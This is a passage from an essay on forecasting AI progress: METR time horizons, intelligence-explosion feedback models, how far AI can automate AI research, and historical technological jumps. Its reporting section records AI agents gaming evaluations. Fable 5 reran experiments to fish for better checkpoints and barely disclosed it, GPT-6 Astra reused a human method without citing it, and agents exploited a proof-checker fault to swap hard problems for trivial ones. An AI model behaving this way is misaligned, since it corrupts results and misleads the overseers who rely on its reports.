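The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) finds that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more: when METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

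A time horizon can also jump because human task time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, then climbs almost in a straight line. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR estimates a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Between those two, models crossed the range where difficulty hardly rises, which may account for some of the apparent speed-up since 2024.

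### Does an AI fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's results follow the same law as radioactive decay. In Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

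This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time.

The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes both of METR's figures for two models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
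|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

Both models fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate allows. Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, $k$, to the curve:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

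When $k = 1$, the failure rate is constant, and when $k$ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ for AI agents cluster around 0.6. That value implies an 80% horizon 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon, which is close to the measured ratio for GPT-5.

One interpretation of the falling failure rate is that an agent that gets through the first part of a task has probably understood it and is less likely to go wrong later. But the rate would also fall if each task had its own constant rate and some tasks were harder for AI than others of the same length. If half the tasks in a set had a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half had one of ten hours, the 50% horizon for the whole set would be about 73 minutes and the 80% horizon about 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others, which suggests that differences between tasks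 explain a good part of the departure from a constant rate.

This makes sudden gains less likely for a whole category of work. The table shows the success rate on jobs of a given length as the horizon doubles from an eighth of that length to eight times it:

| Horizon ÷ length of job | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.4% | 6% | 25% | 50% | 71% | 84% | 92% |
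| Falling rate ($k$ = 0.6) | 9% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 63% | 74% | 82% |

With a constant rate, success goes from 6% to 84% in four doublings, or a little over 14 months at the current pace. With the falling rate, going from 9% to 82% takes six doublings, or almost 22 months. A particular job could still go from nearly impossible to routine for AI within a few months, but other jobs of the same length would do so earlier or later. Since jobs also vary in length, the average across an economy should rise even more smoothly, unless many valuable jobs are about equally hard for AI.

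### Must the trend steepen before AGI?

Some forecasters think the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They argue that AGI can do any task a person can, and people can do tasks of any length if they have the time, so an AGI's horizon has no upper limit. An exponential curve, however fast it grows, gives a finite horizon on every date. They conclude that if AGI is going to arrive on some date, the curve must reach infinity by then.

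A simple curve of this kind has each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 3.6 months, the second takes 3.24, the third 2.9, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into $T = 3.6/0.1 = 36$ months. Starting from a horizon of $H_0$, the horizon after $t$ months is

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^{-6.6}$$

Here is how it compares with a constant doubling time:

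| Months from the start | 12 | 24 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with a constant doubling time | 10× | 100× | 570× |
| Growth with shrinking doubling times | 14× | 1,400× | 13,000,000× |

After a year the curves differ by a factor of 1.4, far too little to detect when the confidence interval for one model spans a factor of 12. So past data can do little to rule out a curve that steepens gently. METR found that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola for models up to March 2025, but most of the recent speed-up came later. Particular steep curves are easier to reject. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the curve in AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August.

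The weakest premise is that people can do tasks of any length. People also fail at long tasks. METR's timings of people leave out unsuccessful attempts, and Hamilton's curve for people ($k$ = 0.37) falls with task length too, though more slowly than the curves for AI. An AI that only matched people would therefore have a finite horizon. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours of work. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, an AI would reach that length in 11.5 doublings, or about three and a half years if each doubling takes 3.6 months. Ordinary exponential growth could therefore extend the horizon to the length of a whole career.

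A better version of the argument leaves out infinity and claims only that, beyond some length, tasks stop getting harder as they get longer. Somebody who can run a two-year project can probably run a four-year one. If the same is true for AI, the difficulty curve eventually goes flat, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does between two and 30 minutes. Once ability passed that level, the horizon would jump from months to decades, even though ability was rising no faster than before. This would be a real threshold, and steady improvement in planning and error correction could take an AI across it. Nguyen and Fithian's curve does not flatten above 30 minutes, but METR's set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the curve provides little evidence about projects that last months.

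A steepening curve also needn't reach infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares two equations for the growth of a capability $A$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r \qquad\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = A \ln A$$

If $r$ is above 1, the left-hand equation reaches infinity on a definite date. The right-hand one also outgrows every exponential, but it stays finite at all times because its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series has no limit. In either case, something would have to cause the faster growth, and the usual candidate is AI that does AI research.

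Growth could slow down instead. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From a model of AI progress, they derive that the horizon's growth should be proportional to the growth in computing power. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, they find that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than it would if the past trend continued. Their model assumes that better software alone can't drive runaway progress, so it isn't evidence against that possibility.

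### Could anyone observe an unbounded horizon?

METR's measurements depend on timing people, which gets harder as tasks get longer. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. If each task took a working year, the same exercise would take a century of labour.

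Running out of long tasks also distorts the graph. Saturation flattens the curve on an ordinary benchmark, but it pushes METR's estimates sharply upward. If a model solved every task, its fitted success curve would never fall to 50%, and its estimated horizon would be infinite. The first signs of this problem appeared in May 2026, when METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do. Other evidence suggested that the model was roughly on trend. A sudden rise in the graph could therefore mean either that AI has crossed a threshold or that the tests need longer tasks.

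The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with full instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose completion times METR measures know as little about the project as a new employee would. In METR's follow-up studies, horizons also grew exponentially in other fields, but from very different levels, and models succeeded much less often when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. The November tests included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

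Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons on real research work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons METR's trend implies for the same models. The implied horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because METR had not measured the models directly, and Naam derived the implied horizons from scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Still, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

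Part of it may come from the 80% standard, which is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. An AI with a constant failure rate and a half-life of ten hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours. If 15% of its tasks also fail because a file is missing or an instruction is unclear, the 80% horizon drops to 52 minutes, while the 50% horizon only drops to 7.7 hours. If more than 20% fail for such reasons, the AI can't succeed 80% of the time even on very short tasks.

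Higher standards of reliability are even harder to assess. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, while Hamilton's curve with $k$ = 0.6 implies less than a minute and a half. Ord considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain, though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

An infinite time horizon is also a weaker marker of AGI because it depends on the success rate chosen. An AI that failed 30% of tasks, whether they took ten minutes or ten years, would have an infinite 50% horizon but no 80% horizon, because it wouldn't reach 80% success at any task length.

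## Could the threshold lie in AI's effects rather than its abilities?

An AI that gets slightly better at AI research helps to build its successor, which may then be better at AI research too. If this feedback is strong enough, an ordinary gain in ability could set off very rapid growth, whereas a similar gain at chess would only win the AI a few more games. Something similar could happen outside AI labs if employers or markets reacted to AI all at once. Either threshold would depend on what people use AI for, so a benchmark might show nothing unusual when AI crossed it.

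### From Good to the chain reaction

The British statistician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process could also start with a less capable machine that was good only at designing AI.

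In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite, layer by layer. Each layer raised the average number of new fissions that each fission caused. A reaction dies out if that number is below 1. Fermi let it reach 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

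Yudkowsky argued that a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average is hugely different from one that triggers 1.0006. In the first case, one improvement leads to about 1,670 in all and then the process stops. In the second, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,160 rounds for as long as the conditions last. Fermi's team knew in advance which layer would make the pile critical because they had measured the neutrons as it grew, and they could not have predicted this from the number of layers alone.

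### When does the feedback accelerate?

Economists have a simple model of research that gives the condition for AI. Let $A$ be the level of AI software and $R$ the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

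While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, better software supplies more or better researchers on the same chips. Setting $R$ equal to $A$ gives a growth rate of

$$k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

which rises over time if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI does all the work. Suppose the first doubling of $A$ takes 12 months:

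| $\lambda - \beta$ | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.2 | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

The difference is large by the end. But the second doubling takes 10.4 months in the bottom row and 13.8 in the top row, so someone watching the first two years could easily mistake one case for the other.

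Research does get harder in other fields. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they also estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, as companies buy more and better chips and use them more efficiently. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many automated researchers after a little more than a year.

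Adding researchers doesn't automatically increase research, because they need computing power for experiments and have to wait for results. If effort rises only as $A^s$, with $s$ below 1, the condition for acceleration becomes $s\lambda > \beta$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, $s$ would have to exceed two thirds.

### The last few tasks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days remain, so the project goes ten times as fast. In general, automating a share $f$ of the work can speed it up by at most

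$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

| Share automated | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible speed-up | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 100× |

Amdahl's law says that speeding up part of a process has a limited effect on the whole, because the other parts still take as long as before. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan use it to argue that speeding up some tasks a hundredfold might hardly accelerate AI progress. If AI does half the work 100 times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole goes only 1.98 times as fast.

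The same formula shows how steady automation could have a sudden effect. Suppose AI takes over another 10% of the original work each year. Going from 50% to 60% raises the limit from 2 to 2.5, going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10, and automating the last 10% removes it. Progress would speed up modestly for years and then enormously, even though automation grew by the same amount each year.

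That depends on what the last tasks are. If they involve judging which experiments are worth running, a better AI might do them. If they consist of waiting for a training run to finish or a chip factory to open, $f$ may never get close to 100%. The limit also assumes a fixed mix of tasks. A laboratory with almost free programming might replace one expensive experiment with many cheap ones, and so exceed the limit. But it might also need people for new work, such as checking what the AI did.

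### A threshold that is hard to see

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* turns Yudkowsky's analogy into a quantity that researchers could try to measure, a reproduction number for improvements in AI:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after evaluating, training and deploying the next system, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects fade. In the economists' model, where AI supplies all the effort and none of the benefit is lost, the number is $\lambda/\beta$.

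In this model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, so fast progress doesn't prove that $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ has passed 1. And when $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is just above 1, improvements amplify so slowly that nobody could tell the process from ordinary acceleration. A faster fall in pretraining loss, like the one since early 2026, therefore can't show by itself whether $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ has passed 1.

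The time between one AI system and its successor also limits the speed. If $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 2, the extra capability from an improvement can double at most once per development cycle, however many AI researchers are at work. The paper assumes that each cycle takes six months.

The paper simulates several strengths of feedback on its scale from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current approach), with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The two middle columns below follow from its formula:

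| Strength of feedback ($a$) | $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ today | $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ at AGI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Progress does not start to amplify itself at AGI in any of these scenarios. With $a = 3$, the reproduction number rises above 1 at about 0.11 on the capability scale and falls back below it at 0.30, because progress gets harder. This period ends well before AGI, but it still brings AGI forward by 11 years. In the two fastest scenarios, the reproduction number is already above 1 today.

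The 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys, but nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so the paper chose values that would produce different behaviour. The resulting dates are therefore not forecasts, and the overall pattern is more informative than the numbers. Even feedback that never passes 1 can shorten the wait, and strong feedback shortens the time between AGI and superintelligence far more than it shortens the time to AGI.

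Laboratories can also cross the threshold as a group when none has crossed it alone. Suppose an improvement at any of three laboratories leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.25 at each of the other two, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. The total is 1.1, so improvements multiply across the group, but a company that looked only at its own research would count 0.6 and miss this.

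### How much AI research can AI do?

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on the automated share. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Completely automating 26% of the work would make the whole at most 1.35 times as fast, although AI also helps people with the work they lead.

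Anthropic's August risk report is consistent with a moderate effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled. The bottleneck limit explains how both can be true. If programming used to take 40% of the staff's time, automating 90% of it would make their work at most 1.6 times as fast overall.

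Tests of whole research projects show which parts of the work AI can't yet do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, *InnovationEval*, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each started with a strong existing training method and 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. The models had to invent a better method without internet access. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it.

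Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

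Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data also fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reimplementing the method without mentioning its source. So having the idea was only part of the difficulty. People also had to check every result, and remaining work of this kind limits the speed-up from automation.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a less restricted task. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if it had been submitted to a conference.

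The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the money for the model. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

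Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan were already known to be sceptical of explosive progress, and they openly discuss this possible bias. The alternatives have problems too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer who submits many AI-written papers can also announce only the one that is accepted.

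In both experiments, people supplied the problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own questions and finished five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers to be around workshop standard, below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty low. Nobody had compared the AI reviewers' judgments with those of human reviewers. During development, the kind of research the system produced depended heavily on the one or two sentences that set its subject area.

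These results suggest that AI can do much of the engineering but lacks the judgement to run a good project. If so, AI should have a modest effect on the pace of research now, and better judgement could make that effect large. Anthropic has tested a small part of this judgement by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

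Failures in these tests may also become outdated quickly, since Kinniment and colleagues found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A better estimate of the automated share would need a list of everything that AI researchers do. Epoch AI has made a first attempt, rating more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. Forecasters could track such a list as well as test scores, though they would also need to weight each task by the time it takes.

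### Why sudden economic effects might not follow

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology) argues that no level of capability will have sudden effects on the world. It calls the atomic bomb an "anti-analogy" for AI, because AI has to spread through an economy before it changes much. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread. Businesses have to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt the law. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and at 3% an economy takes 23 years to double.

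They expect workers to adapt during that time by moving from tasks that AI makes cheap to tasks it can't yet do, which changes what work counts as economically valuable. Growth also depends on the slowest parts of the economy. Making scientific discoveries cheaper won't help much if the delay lies in applying them, just as inventing a steam engine would not have been enough to start an industrial revolution in the Roman Empire.

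They also don't expect the first country with AGI to dominate the others. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly, and when they wrote in 2025, Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If putting AI to use takes decades, a lead of a few months gives little advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to the risk of losing control by distinguishing capability from power, which is what people allow a system to do. They think businesses have strong incentives to keep AI under supervision, and that regulation can strengthen those incentives. They see no reason for the incentives to disappear at whatever point people call AGI.

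### Ways the effects could still be sudden

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Narayanan, Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to develop better AI and would sell only enough products to fund the work. Most of the progress would then happen out of sight. When the companies applied their systems to the rest of the economy, the change would seem sudden to everyone else, even if it had been gradual inside the companies.

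Narayanan replied that AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use, which would force companies to release it along the way. He said he would substantially revise his views if AI systems inside the companies were rapidly gaining authority over broad areas of work, up to the level of a team leader. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads a quarter of its research, which is a step in that direction, but leading supervised projects is some way from approving purchases or managing staff.

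Cotra also objected that slow diffusion describes how long it takes to automate the last job, which the most cautious employers and the most heavily regulated professions delay. She was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. Criminals and hostile states don't wait for regulators or retrain their staff first, so slow adoption by hospitals is no evidence that harmful uses will spread slowly.

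Competition could also make ordinary adoption abrupt. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in a 1978 model of collective behaviour. Suppose there are 100 firms. One adopts AI whatever the others do, a second adopts once one firm has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 adopt. If the second firm instead waits for two others, the process stops after the first firm, even though only one firm has become less willing. If a small improvement in AI then led the second firm to adopt, all the rest would follow.

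Real firms are less neatly arranged, and a bank doesn't respond to the same competitors as a farm, so a cascade is more plausible within one industry than across an economy. A cascade also wouldn't remove the practical delays that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on, because a firm that decides today to replace its accounting system still needs time to do it.

The distinction between capability and power also has a weakness, because people can give AI more access than they realise. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. Nobody had decided to let the agents rewrite the problems, but one agent discovered that a fault in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to others. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no means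 to stop it.

### The economic evidence so far

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. Companies and consumers have clearly not waited decades to start paying for AI. The figure also counts against one part of Cotra's scenario, since these companies are doing much more than keeping a few products on sale, though they may need that much money to fund their research.

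Yet $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. If that revenue doubled every year, it would take about seven years to pass a tenth of today's output. That would be much faster than electricity spread, but the sales figures would still give governments and businesses advance warning. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of AI's effects, because customers could be paying far less than the value of what AI does or, if they are experimenting, more.

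Employment records show less change, and studies disagree about how much of it comes from AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of workers.

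Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause, such as a weak labour market. Even if AI explains the whole American gap, it has affected one age group in some occupations rather than employment in general.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the idea of a sudden upheaval. None of these studies reports a sharp break after the release of a particular model. But if AI caused the American gap, it began to affect jobs noticeably within four years of ChatGPT's release. "Decades" would then describe how long the full change may take, with its first effects already visible.

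The evidence is a weaker guide to what will happen later. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim covers AI far more capable than today's, including systems that meet demanding definitions of AGI, and no such system has been on sale. Hong found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If employers are waiting for AI that meets that standard, four years of gradual change can't show how quickly they would act once it arrived.

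Falling costs could shorten the delay. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. They use the term "cognitive industrialization" for today's AI abilities becoming a cheap commodity, which would happen even if the best models stopped improving. Businesses would still have to reorganise to use these abilities, but they would forgo far more money by waiting.

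On this basis, the paper describes a series of changes in society, of which cheap mental work would be the first. Further advances could come from larger models, new methods, large groups of AI systems or AI research by AI, each of which faces different obstacles. A new drug has to go through trials, for instance, whereas a faster program can be in use the same day. Genewein and colleagues present this as a possibility rather than a prediction, and acknowledge that feedback in AI research might fizzle out, perhaps because nobody can evaluate the new systems fast enough.

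### Would AGI mark either threshold?

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. The median person can't do AI research, so such a system might do little to speed up progress, except perhaps by running fast and in many copies. An AI that specialised in AI research could start a powerful feedback loop even if it failed at tasks most people can do, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive self-improvement.

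A stricter definition, under which AGI must match the best people at every cognitive task, comes closer. Such a system could do all the mental work of AI research, so human thinking would no longer be a bottleneck. A definition that requires only "most" tasks doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining few per cent might be what holds research back. Even the strict definition leaves out computing power and the time experiments take, and it doesn't ensure that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.

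AI's economic effects depend on the standards of particular employers, which have little to do with any test of general intelligence. A translation agency may need AI to excel at only one skill, while a hospital may want years of evidence and a change in the law before using it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but AI would probably change the economy for years before it met that definition.

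Some developers have begun to set thresholds for AI research directly. Google DeepMind has separate ones for automating machine-learning research and for accelerating it. FutureSearch notes that the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, and it estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report a crossing by the end of 2027.

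## What do past technologies and past forecasts say about the chance of a jump?

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship, and liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. That year the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. At the rate ships were improving, reaching that speed would have taken centuries. The research group AI Impacts has searched the history of technology for similar jumps to estimate how likely one is in AI.

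### Counting jumps

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years it actually took. If a record has been rising by two units a year and a new machine beats it by 200 units after five years, the discontinuity is 100 minus five, or 95 years.

Computer chess is one example of a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that the rating of the best program jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the jump at four years' worth, in 2008. Such figures depend on the researchers' judgement of how the old trend would have continued.

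Either figure is too small to count in the group's main survey, which starts at ten years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. Twenty of them contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred. Many of these came from patchy records, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the past. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century:

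| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
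| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looks for the causes of sudden jumps in technology. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that record-breaking liners averaged by 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to compete with them. The speed and range of aeroplanes grew steadily, and when their range reached about 1,600 miles, sixteen years of gains in speed appeared at once in the record for crossing the Atlantic. Missiles produced a similar jump. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so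 the first one to do so was bound to beat every aeroplane by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone following rockets could have predicted this.

Nuclear weapons combined a newly discovered source of energy, enormous spending, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun had fewer such advantages. In both cases, somebody decided to build something extreme, and the result was of little use. The ship never filled its holds, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

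Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Some famous inventions produced no jump. Penicillin, for example, did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly.

For a forecaster of AI, the transatlantic flight of 1919 is the most useful case. People could have anticipated it from the range of aeroplanes, but not from the speed of ships. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be like the aeroplane, a separate technology that improves unnoticed until it overtakes language models. ARC-AGI-3 may be a small example of the same pattern, since the models' skill at working out games raised their scores much more once the harness let them keep their earlier reasoning.

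### What is the base rate?

In the survey, a trend had a clear jump of a century or more of progress about once in 1,000 years. About 1.4% of new data points were jumps of that kind, and they accounted for 14% of all the progress.

These figures lead to very different forecasts for AI. The first implies a 1% chance of such a jump in any one decade. But if AI companies set a dozen records a year on some measure, and each has a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one jump is about 16% a year. The first figure is low largely because it counts long stretches in which little happened, unlike the current period in AI. The 14% figure seems the best starting point, because it corresponds to the chance that a given piece of progress, such as the step to AGI, comes in a jump. It is still too high for an ordinary trend, since AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

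A bigger difficulty is that a century of progress is an odd unit for AI. METR's time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a jump of ten years' progress, which AI Impacts would class as "moderate", would take the horizon from 27 hours to 270 billion hours. A jump of a single year's progress, from 27 hours to 270, would be dramatic enough for most purposes, but the AI Impacts survey did not count jumps that small.

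It included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no ten-year jump in either. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend covered only two years.

### Is AGI a special case?

A base rate matters less if AGI differs from other technologies in some relevant way. AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that it does and found none convincing, but it calls the question open.

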